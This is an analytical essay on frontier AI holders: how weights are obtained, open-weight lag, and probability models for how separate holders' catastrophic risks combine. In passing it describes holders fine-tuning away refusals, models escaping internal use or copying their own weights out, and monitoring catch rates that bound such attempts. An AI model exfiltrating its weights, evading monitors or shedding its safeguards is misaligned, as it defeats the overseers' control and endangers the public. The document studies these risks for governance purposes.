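# Reckless holders of frontier AI models and whether the least careful one sets the catastrophic risk

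## What it means to hold a frontier model, and who does

Frontier models are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models, often spending billions of dollars a year, and some publish them for anyone to download. Whoever has a copy decides how well to guard it, who can use it and how much it may do without supervision. A model that can write good software can also help break into other people's software, so these decisions affect the safety of people who had no part in them. It is an open question whether the chance of a catastrophe depends mainly on the least careful holder.

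Suppose ten organisations hold equally capable models. Nine of them test the model before use, keep its files on well-protected machines and have someone check what it does. The tenth strips out the protections, leaves the files on a poorly defended server and lets the model act on the internet overnight with nobody watching. If the danger depends on the tenth alone, the situation has a weakest-link structure, meaning that the participant who does least determines the outcome for everyone and extra effort by the other nine reduces the danger very little. If each of the ten adds a share of risk, the nine still matter, and together may matter more than the tenth, since careful organisations can be very large. Deciding which description is right first requires knowing what the ten possess and how they got it.

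### Holders and customers

A holder is a person or organisation that has a copy of a frontier model's weights and can run the model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Once trained, the model is those weights, stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run or alter it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

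Most people who use frontier models are not holders. They send requests to a developer's service, and the weights stay with the developer, so the safeguards that stop the model from giving dangerous help remain in force. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. Others are separate programs that block bad requests and answers, or monitoring that lets staff notice abuse and close an account. A holder need not run the filters or the monitoring, and can weaken the refusals with further training. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, likewise says that a developer can impose safeguards when it controls the weights, but a user who controls them can easily disable the safeguards.

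The difference grows when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A customer's agent runs on the developer's service, so the developer can cut it off. When a holder runs an agent, the holder may be the only one who can stop it. Customers can be careless too, but how far their carelessness goes depends on what the developer permits, so it partly reflects the developer's choices.

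### What care consists of

Care is how much a holder does to prevent serious harm. Its three parts are safety practices (testing, security and safeguards), caution in release, and restraint in letting agents act alone. An outlier holder takes far less care than most others, and may be an outlier in one of these parts but unremarkable in the rest.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, Moonshot took a safety measure that lowered performance but also made the least reversible release decision available, a difference that a single score for "care" would hide. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released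 version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released version still scored almost 48 points higher than K3. Moonshot then published the weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

Conversely, a company may keep its weights in-house and still run thousands of agents on its own systems with little supervision. The AI Lab Watch post treats this as a leading worry about future models, because a model with aims its developer did not intend could subvert the safeguards during internal use, before any customer had seen it.

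### Four ways to get a copy

**Training a model** takes money above all. The research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2026 computing commitment at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Famous founders and ample funding do not guarantee a place at the frontier. In October 2026, the forecasting firm FutureSearch judged Thinking Machines Lab far from the frontier and noted that SSI, another well-known newcomer, had released no models.

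A developer can follow the leaders closely with much less computation than they use. In the data behind its capability index, Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of January 2026, with a score of 148 and 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, with a score of 150 and a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 operations. On those figures, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 about half a year later, with around an eleventh of the computation.

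This route selects for organisations that have something to lose from a disaster, because they have investors, a public name and assets that a court can reach. They are also easy for a regulator to find. According to the California Department of Technology, the state's legal definition of a frontier developer depends on having trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. But a careless organisation can still take this route if it is rich enough, and the need to earn back tens of billions of dollars is itself a reason to release early. The legal threshold also misses developers that follow the leaders at lower cost. By Epoch AI's figure, Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation that the definition requires.

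**Being given the weights** requires the developer's trust. Cloud companies are the largest case, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with both, has also rented capacity to Anthropic. A cloud company counts as a holder only if its staff could copy or run the weights on its machines, which depends on encryption, access rules and contracts. Business partners and government agencies can also receive copies. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 publicly, selected partners were testing its deployment, and vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running open-weight models, reported that both Moonshot and the vLLM team had approved these partners.

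When a holder gives another organisation its model, somebody with a stake in the outcome has assessed the recipient first, so this route tends to favour careful holders. But it depends on the giver's judgement, and givers choose partners for their chips and customers as well as their caution. Each additional copy also creates another place the model could be stolen from.

An **open-weight model** is one whose weights, also called parameters, anyone may download, and downloading it requires only hardware. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral had done the same a few days earlier with a model of one trillion parameters.

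Kimi K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights in four bits each, or half a byte, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. To run the model, the chips must hold all of the weights in fast memory, with room left for computation. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, and notes that the model "can barely fit" in one such Nvidia server. Running it on the earlier B200 takes at least sixteen chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the newer model in the same size class, so its hardware needs should be similar.

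A machine like this is out of reach for most households but not for a small company, and the rental firm Vast.ai, in *Kimi K3*, offers the same class of hardware on demand. A user post on Hugging Face, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes a cheaper option, an old two-processor server with a lot of ordinary memory, on the reasoning that the model uses only 16 of its 896 "expert" components at each step. The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025, in a study listed in its *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

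Nobody checks whether people who download open-weight models will use them carefully. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can modify the models to suit their needs and can also remove the guardrails. Most downloaders probably have ordinary reasons, such as cost, privacy or a wish to adapt the model to their own work. But people who want a model without safeguards have an added reason to download one rather than subscribe, so they are probably overrepresented among downloaders. Governments have so far allowed these downloads. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing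 models for cyber risk did not cover open models either.

**Theft** requires skill and a willingness to break the law, and of the four routes it most directly favors careless holders. A thief has already disregarded the developer's wishes and has no customers or regulator to answer to. A state intelligence service is a partial exception, since it might guard a stolen model closely because much of the value depends on others not having it. But the AI Lab Watch post points out that a sophisticated thief may sell the weights, publish them or store them badly, allowing much less sophisticated people to get them.

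The difficulty of stealing a model's weights depends on its developer's security, which people in the field grade on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The post argued that the models of mid-2025 needed level 3, because criminals might steal the weights and spread them, and that real assurance would take level 5, the level needed against states. At the time, Google DeepMind claimed level 2. Anthropic claimed protection against organised cybercrime groups, but its standard did not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Those claims are more than a year old, and the companies may have improved their security since. While good open-weight models exist, a thief gains only the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best free one.

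### How many developers, and how far ahead

There is no agreed count of frontier developers because "frontier" has no agreed definition. Epoch AI says it uses no formal criteria to select companies for its database of those near the frontier. Its estimates of computing power cover five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). At the end of 2025, these estimates ranged from the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million for OpenAI.

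Counting by performance gives a different list of about the same length. In March 2026, six developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare models' answers side by side, according to a United Nations University summary of Stanford's AI Index. A 25-point gap means that the higher-ranked model wins about 54 comparisons in 100, so users had only a slight preference among the six.

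A looser count would include Epoch AI's five, the six Chinese firms that it describes as the country's leading ones, and Mistral and Amazon, which both published large open-weight models in late 2026, for a total of thirteen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar number of companies, twelve, published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, though these may not be the same ones. Five or six companies therefore hold a frontier model on a strict count, and about a dozen do on a looser one.

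These are counts of developers. The number of holders is larger by an unknown amount, which depends on how close the downloadable models come to the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla used data on the length of task that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dated individual releases against a general index of performance. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking skills, as did a second Epoch AI study. *How far behind are open models?* separated benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

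| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best US open-weight model | 175 days at release |
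| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

A reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by three to four months in general ability and about six in hacking. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that the general estimate may be too low, since developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public test questions. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release.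 Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the real frontier.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but had not yet reached users.

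The lag is perhaps most useful as a measure of how long defenders have to prepare. When a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, only the developer, anyone the developer has trusted with a copy, and any successful thief can use it without safeguards. If the pattern of 2026 holds, anyone who can rent an eight-chip server will be able to do the same some months later.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

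California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers one definition of the harm at issue. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, as the law firm Orrick explained in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Such an incident could result from misuse, where somebody uses a model to do harm on purpose; from an accident, where a model fails at a well-intentioned task; or from a loss of control, where a model acts against its holder's wishes and nobody can readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues group the last two as malfunctions. An outlier holder matters differently in each of the three cases.

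The weakest-link view fits misuse best. An attacker refused by nine services needs only one more that will help, or a model to download. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a careful developer therefore need only keep its model from helping attackers more than the open-weight, weakly protected and stolen models they could use anyway. On this argument, the least careful holder of a sufficiently capable model sets the level of protection for everyone. California's definition, however, excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from what a California State Assembly analysis calls "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on that exclusion by pointing to a rival's laxer model.

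The argument has two weaknesses. It assumes the tenth model is "sufficiently capable", but during the months when that model lags behind, it may not be good enough for the attack, and the refusals of the other nine can then prevent it. Models can also be used for defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, and the company had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That reply seems strong for hospitals but weaker for large software companies, which can patch quickly.

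Accidents differ from attacks because no one is seeking out the holder with the weakest protection. Each holder's accidents come from its own use of its model, so the risk depends on how much it uses the model as well as how carefully. A careful company whose agents carry out a billion tasks may cause serious accidents more often than a reckless one whose agents carry out a thousand. An unusually reckless holder is therefore dangerous mainly if it also operates at a large scale, or if it gives its agents access to something like a power grid, where a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

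For loss of control to happen, a model must first be capable enough to get round the people and systems meant to contain it. The newest models are the most likely to be capable enough, and at first only their developers hold them. For this kind of catastrophe, an unusually careless developer among the five or thirteen would therefore worry us more than a far more reckless person running last spring's model on a rented server. The precautions that matter also differ. Security and limits on what agents may do help a great deal against a model escaping during internal use, while refusing to publish its weights does little. But if some level of capability makes escape feasible, unscreened people may be running agents at that level within months of a closed model reaching it.

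## How the risks of separate holders add up

An outlier holder affects the risks of misuse, accidents and loss of control in different ways, so the holders' risks combine differently for each. Let p_i be the chance that holder i causes a catastrophe in a given year, N the number of holders, and P the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Most arguments about reckless holders rely on one of four rules, often unstated, for calculating P from the p_i.

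| Rule | Formula | Condition | P for nine holders at 0.1% and one at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders | P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N) | Any holder can cause a catastrophe alone, and their failures are unrelated | 5.85% |
| Worst holder | P = the largest p_i | Whatever would defeat a careful holder would also defeat the worst one | 5% |
| First developer | P = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + … + w_Nq_N | The first to reach a dangerous capability settles the outcome for everyone | 0.59% if all ten are equally likely to be first |
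| Total use | P = 1 − (1 − r_1)^u_1 × … × (1 − r_N)^u_N | Every task carries its own small, unrelated risk | 5.85%, if use and risk per task produce those percentages |

In the first-developer rule, w_i is the chance that holder i is the first developer, and q_i is the chance of catastrophe if it is. In the total-use rule, u_i is the number of tasks holder i runs in a year, and r_i is the risk per task.

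The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured p_i for a real developer. All four rules also treat each holder's care as fixed, but competitors may take more or less care in response to one another.

### Any holder can cause a catastrophe

A year passes without a catastrophe only if no holder causes one. If the holders' failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of each holder's chance of not causing one. For the ten holders in the table, this is 0.999⁹ × 0.95 = 0.9415, which leaves a 5.85% chance of a catastrophe.

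| Change | P |
|---|---|
| None | 5.85% |
| The nine careful holders halve their risk | 5.43% |
| The outlier halves its risk | 3.37% |
| The outlier disappears | 0.90% |

Persuading nine organisations to halve their risk lowers P by about 0.4 percentage points, while persuading the outlier to do so lowers it by about 2.5 points. Under the independent rule every holder adds some risk, unlike in a weakest-link structure, but with these numbers the two lead to nearly the same priorities.

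When there are many holders, reducing the risk from the more careful ones can lower the combined risk more than reducing the risk from the least careful one. A thousand holders at 0.1% each give P = 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%. Adding a holder at 5% raises this only to 65.1%. Halving the risk of each of the thousand then lowers P to 42.4%, while halving only the outlier's risk lowers P by less than one point.

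Under this rule, a holder with a 5% annual risk contributes as much as about 51 holders at 0.1% each, so the outlier contributes more than all the ordinary holders combined only if there are fewer than about 51 of them. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers. The people who download open-weight models could far outnumber 51, but that threshold applies only if each of them poses a 0.1% risk a year. At one in a million each, it would take about 51,000 of them to match the outlier.

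Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same rule to ask how long a civilisation survives once many people can end it. If E people each have a yearly chance P of doing so, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E·y), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos counted about 180,000 authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques and used that number as a proxy for E. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

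That count is probably much too high. Sotos's definition of E requires the whole capability, including the means to make and deliver a weapon. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Counting downloads would likewise overstate the number of dangerous AI holders, since most people who have the files lack the hardware, skill or other materials needed to cause a catastrophe.

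By the survival formula, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe from the ten holders passes 50% in the twelfth year. Without the outlier, it would take about 77 years to pass 50%.

Sotos also observes that, for a given average risk, differences between the participants make survival less likely. The effect is small in this example. Ten identical holders at the average of 0.59% would give P = 5.75%, against 5.85% for the unequal ten. The outlier is dangerous because it raises the average so much. The exception is a holder certain to cause a catastrophe, which makes P 100% however careful the others are.

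### Only the worst holder counts

Misuse can follow a different rule, since an attacker can try every holder's service. If anyone who can get past strong safeguards can also get past the weakest, the attacker succeeds exactly when the weakest safeguards fail, and P equals the risk of the worst holder. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the term "weakest-link" for goods that, like safety in this case, depend on the smallest contribution.

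For the ten holders, P is now 5%. Extra care by the nine safer holders doesn't change it, halving the outlier's risk lowers it to 2.5%, and removing the outlier lowers it to 0.1%. A thousand holders at 0.1% each also give a P of 0.1%, compared with 63.2% under the independent rule, because the others can also stop any attacker whom one of them can stop.

The condition is strict. The holders' safeguards must rank in the same order of difficulty for every attacker, and the worst holder's model must be capable enough for the attack. If one company's filters miss requests in a rare language and another's miss requests disguised as fiction, each company is the easier target for some attackers, and P rises towards the independent figure.

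However the holders' failures are related, P is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks. For the ten holders, those limits are 5% and 5.9%, so it hardly matters whether the independent or the worst-holder rule is right. For the thousand, the limits are 0.1% and 100%. Any claim about the danger from many holders therefore depends on an assumption about how their failures are related.

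The choice of rule also underlies a dispute about "marginal risk", the practice of judging a model by how much danger it adds to what others have already created. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects this practice. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. It also argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

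That is nearly right under the independent rule (the exact figure is 9.6%). A second careless laboratory almost doubles the danger under that rule, but adds none under the worst-holder rule. The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest for misuse by attackers who already have an equally good alternative. It is weak for accidents, because an accident at one holder does not prevent an accident at another.

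### The first developer decides

For loss of control, some writers assume that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful and transformative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as winner-takes-all, but with a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with what people intended, harming winner and losers alike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of catastrophe if malevolent developers gain a decisive advantage, or if incautious ones fail to align their system.

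P is then the average of the holders' risks, weighted by each one's chance of being first. The percentages in the example now mean the chance of catastrophe if that holder wins. If all ten are equally likely to win, P is 0.59%, about a tenth of the independent figure, because a careful holder wins nine times out of ten and the outlier then adds no risk. P rises to 5% if the outlier is certain to win and falls to 0.1% if it has no chance. Under this rule, a holder's recklessness matters only if the holder is also fast enough to have a chance of winning. If cutting corners is what makes a developer fast, a reckless holder could be more likely to win, which would raise P.

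An extra developer adds little risk if the others are just as careless and at least one of them is already likely to reach the deadly level of capability. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of reaching that level and only a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough by then. The chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the first to do so has a 90% chance of having failed to align its system, so the catastrophic risk is 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.9 points.

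The rule's weak point is its assumption that a safe winner prevents everyone else from failing later. To do that, the winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take control over others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the chance of gaining one may be lower than it seems, even for the first developer to reach AGI. Without that advantage, the second developer adds its own risk, then the third, and the independent rule applies again. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few months in 2026, so a careful winner might have little time to use its lead. The first developer can fail catastrophically without such an advantage, so being careless and early is dangerous under either rule.

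### Risk grows with total use

Suppose a careful company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. The company's yearly risk is about 0.1%. A reckless holder runs a thousand times the risk on each task but carries out only 100,000 tasks a year, so its yearly risk is about 0.01%. It would have to carry out a million tasks a year to match the careful company. The larger operator contributes more accident risk as long as the ratio of its tasks to the smaller one's is greater than the ratio of the smaller one's risk per task to its own.

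The total-use rule is the independent rule with an explanation of where p_i comes from. Under it, care per task is a poor guide to how dangerous a holder is, because a company that halves the risk of each task but triples the number of tasks becomes about 50% more dangerous.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a related case in which the damage accumulates. Bostrom imagines a far more severe version of global warming, in which many people each do slight harm because they have an incentive to, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. No participant could cause the catastrophe alone, and one who does much more harm than the others matters only in proportion to their share of the total.

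Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call it naive to apply the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to n AI systems running at one company, partly because the developer may notice failed attempts and respond. They consider a strict policy in which the developer shuts down all its systems after the first clear attempt at something catastrophic, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. The risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are unrelated, that chance is the success rate divided by the sum of the success rate and the catch rate.

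Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 49% and the rest fail unnoticed, and that the first catch ends the attempts. The chance that a success comes before a catch is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, however many attempts the systems would otherwise make. The naive formula, which ignores detection, gives 63% for a hundred attempts. If a less watchful developer catches only 4%, the chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Good monitoring can therefore keep risk from rising with scale, which weakens the case that the largest operator always contributes the most risk. Clymer and colleagues note that this protection is limited because systems can learn from unnoticed attempts, and many systems that misbehave at once may succeed before anyone can respond.

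### How bad the worst of many holders is likely to be

The outlier's 5% risk in the example so far was an assumption. The worst holder's likely risk depends on how many holders there are and how widely their risks differ. A common assumption for quantities that differ by multiples is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If the median holder's risk is 0.1% a year and the standard deviation is 1.5 on the log scale, about two thirds of holders fall within a factor of 4.5 of the median, between 0.02% and 0.45%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds fall within a factor of 1.65.

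The worst of N holders is below a given risk level only if all N are below it. The worst holder's median risk is therefore the level that each holder has a 0.5^(1/N) chance of being below. For ten holders, that chance is 93.3%, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. The worst holder's median risk is then 0.1% × e^(1.5 × 1.5), or about 0.95%. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups, along with the average P under the independent rule.

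| Number of holders | Worst holder, wide spread (1.5) | P, wide spread | Worst holder, narrow spread (0.5) | P, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95% | 3.0% | 0.21% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 27% | 0.34% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 95% | 0.49% | 68% |

With the wide spread, going from ten holders to a thousand makes the worst one almost 13 times as dangerous, even though the typical holder is unchanged. With the narrow spread, the worst holder's risk only slightly more than doubles. Under the worst-holder rule, the figures in these columns determine the total risk, so a growing number of holders is alarming mainly if their risks differ widely.

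Under the independent rule, adding holders raises both the total risk and the risk from the worst holder, but the total grows faster, so the worst holder's share shrinks. With the wide spread, the worst of ten holders accounts for roughly a third of their summed risk, but the worst of a thousand accounts for about 4%. If the distribution had a heavier tail than the lognormal, the worst of a thousand could still account for a large share.

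The calculation also assumes that new holders resemble the old ones, which is doubtful. Going from ten developers to a thousand unscreened downloaders probably changes the median and the spread as well as N.

### Misjudgement and malice

A holder can be an outlier without being careless in the ordinary sense. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects all the others, and will take it if they estimate its value to be positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one member overestimates its value enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

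In the model, each member's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each member has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the step to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − 0.841^N, which is 49.9% for four members, 57.8% for five and 82% for ten. If the step is much more harmful, with a true value of −3, each member has only a 0.13% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one member takes the step is then 1.3% in a group of ten and 74% in a group of a thousand.

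The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item, and so may have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from this curse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and became one of the country's most reviled pests.

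Publishing a model's weights fits the pattern well, since one decision is enough and nobody can reverse it. Screening holders for good intentions would not solve the problem, because it arises even when everyone has them. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group acts alone less readily than their own judgement suggests. In one version, members who know the group's size go ahead only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the estimate's error for two members and 1 for four.

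The same arithmetic can make caution harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a single mistaken member can spoil a plan that needs everyone's agreement. A joint pause in AI development would be such a plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of systems able to help with AI research would make a pause harder to coordinate, because more groups could continue frontier development.

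Critics doubt that the curse is much of a problem in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the 2016 paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly support the principle of conformity. This objection is consistent with the model. When a step is beneficial, it helps to have many people free to take it, because an overcautious majority cannot block it. The curse is therefore a reason for restraint only where most of the disputed steps are harmful, or where the harmful ones are bad enough to outweigh the rest. The second condition is the more plausible one for frontier models.

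Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who want to cause harm and would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if this badly harmed them too. Their motives might include ideological hatred, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. To show when such people matter, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would use one, but that would be enough to destroy many cities.

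If one holder in a million belongs to the residual, the chance that a group contains at least one such holder is 0.001% for ten holders, 1% for 10,000 and 63% for a million. A handful of developers can therefore almost ignore the danger that one of them belongs to the residual, although a single employee or thief still could. If people in the residual sought out models and so made up one holder in 100,000, the chance would reach 63% with only 100,000 holders.

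*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) considers it unlikely that the spread of AI will lead to a vulnerable world of this kind. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread gradually, and argues that they would arrive without safeguards only through many separate decisions. This is a fair criticism of treating disaster as inevitable, since each decision is a chance to do better. But if any one of those decisions could release the capability permanently, having many of them makes an error more likely.

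### Holders of the same model share its faults

The independent rule assumes that one holder's failure has no bearing on another's. Software engineers once made the same assumption about programs. They hoped to build reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. They ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Some programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis without discussing the task.

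In their data, the worst version failed on 0.97% of the tests, and at least one version failed on 1.65%, which is the equivalent of P. Assuming independence would give 1.88%, which overstates P by only about a seventh, even though the assumption was badly wrong about joint failures.

Frontier models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle’s Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training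 data as one cause.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how striking such figures are depends on what one would expect of unrelated models. Even unrelated models may give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Giving a wrong answer on a test is also very different from causing a catastrophe. These studies make it plausible that rival models share some dangerous weaknesses, but they do not measure the size of the overlap. Holders of the same open-weight model, however, start with identical weights, so a trick that defeats the trained refusals in one copy will usually work on every unmodified copy.

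Suppose that half of each holder's 0.1% risk comes from a fault that would affect all thousand holders at once, and the other half from its own conduct. P, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere, then falls from 63% to 39%. If the entire risk came from the shared fault, P would be 0.1%. Shared faults therefore make a catastrophe somewhere less likely if each holder's risk stays the same.

They also make it more likely that many holders fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that large numbers of agents built on a few similar models would have the same failure modes and security vulnerabilities. A thousand simultaneous failures could be catastrophic even if a single one would be only a nuisance, and p_i omits this danger because it counts only catastrophes that one holder causes alone. Some of the responsibility also shifts from the holders to the developer that trained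 the model. If that developer missed a serious fault, the systems of a thousand users who take ordinary care may all have it.

### When others can stop an attempt

The formulas so far assume that nobody outside can stop a holder's failure from becoming a catastrophe. If others stop a share c of failures, each p_i becomes p_i(1 − c). With c at 90%, P for the ten holders falls from 5.85% to 0.59%, and for the thousand at 0.1% it falls from 63.2% to 9.5%. Stopping about 85% of failures would protect the ten-holder world as well as removing the outlier would, without anyone needing to know who the outlier is. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology: controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders could stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen even if the necessary knowledge is widely available. But c is unlikely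 to be the same for every holder. A reckless holder may notice a failure late and report it to nobody, and a determined attacker will look for a supplier that does not screen. If defenders stop 90% of the careful holders' failures but only half of the outlier's, P for the ten holders is 2.6%, almost all of it from the outlier.

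## Models of competition in which the most reckless player sets the pace

The calculations so far held each holder's care fixed. But competitors watch one another, so a reckless holder might add to the danger both through its own conduct and by making the others less careful. Economists have worked out when this should happen. Their earliest result on weakest-link structures was reassuring because it left out rivalry.

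### A good that depends on the smallest contribution

A public good, such as a flood wall, benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the sum rule, people undersupply the good much less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule.

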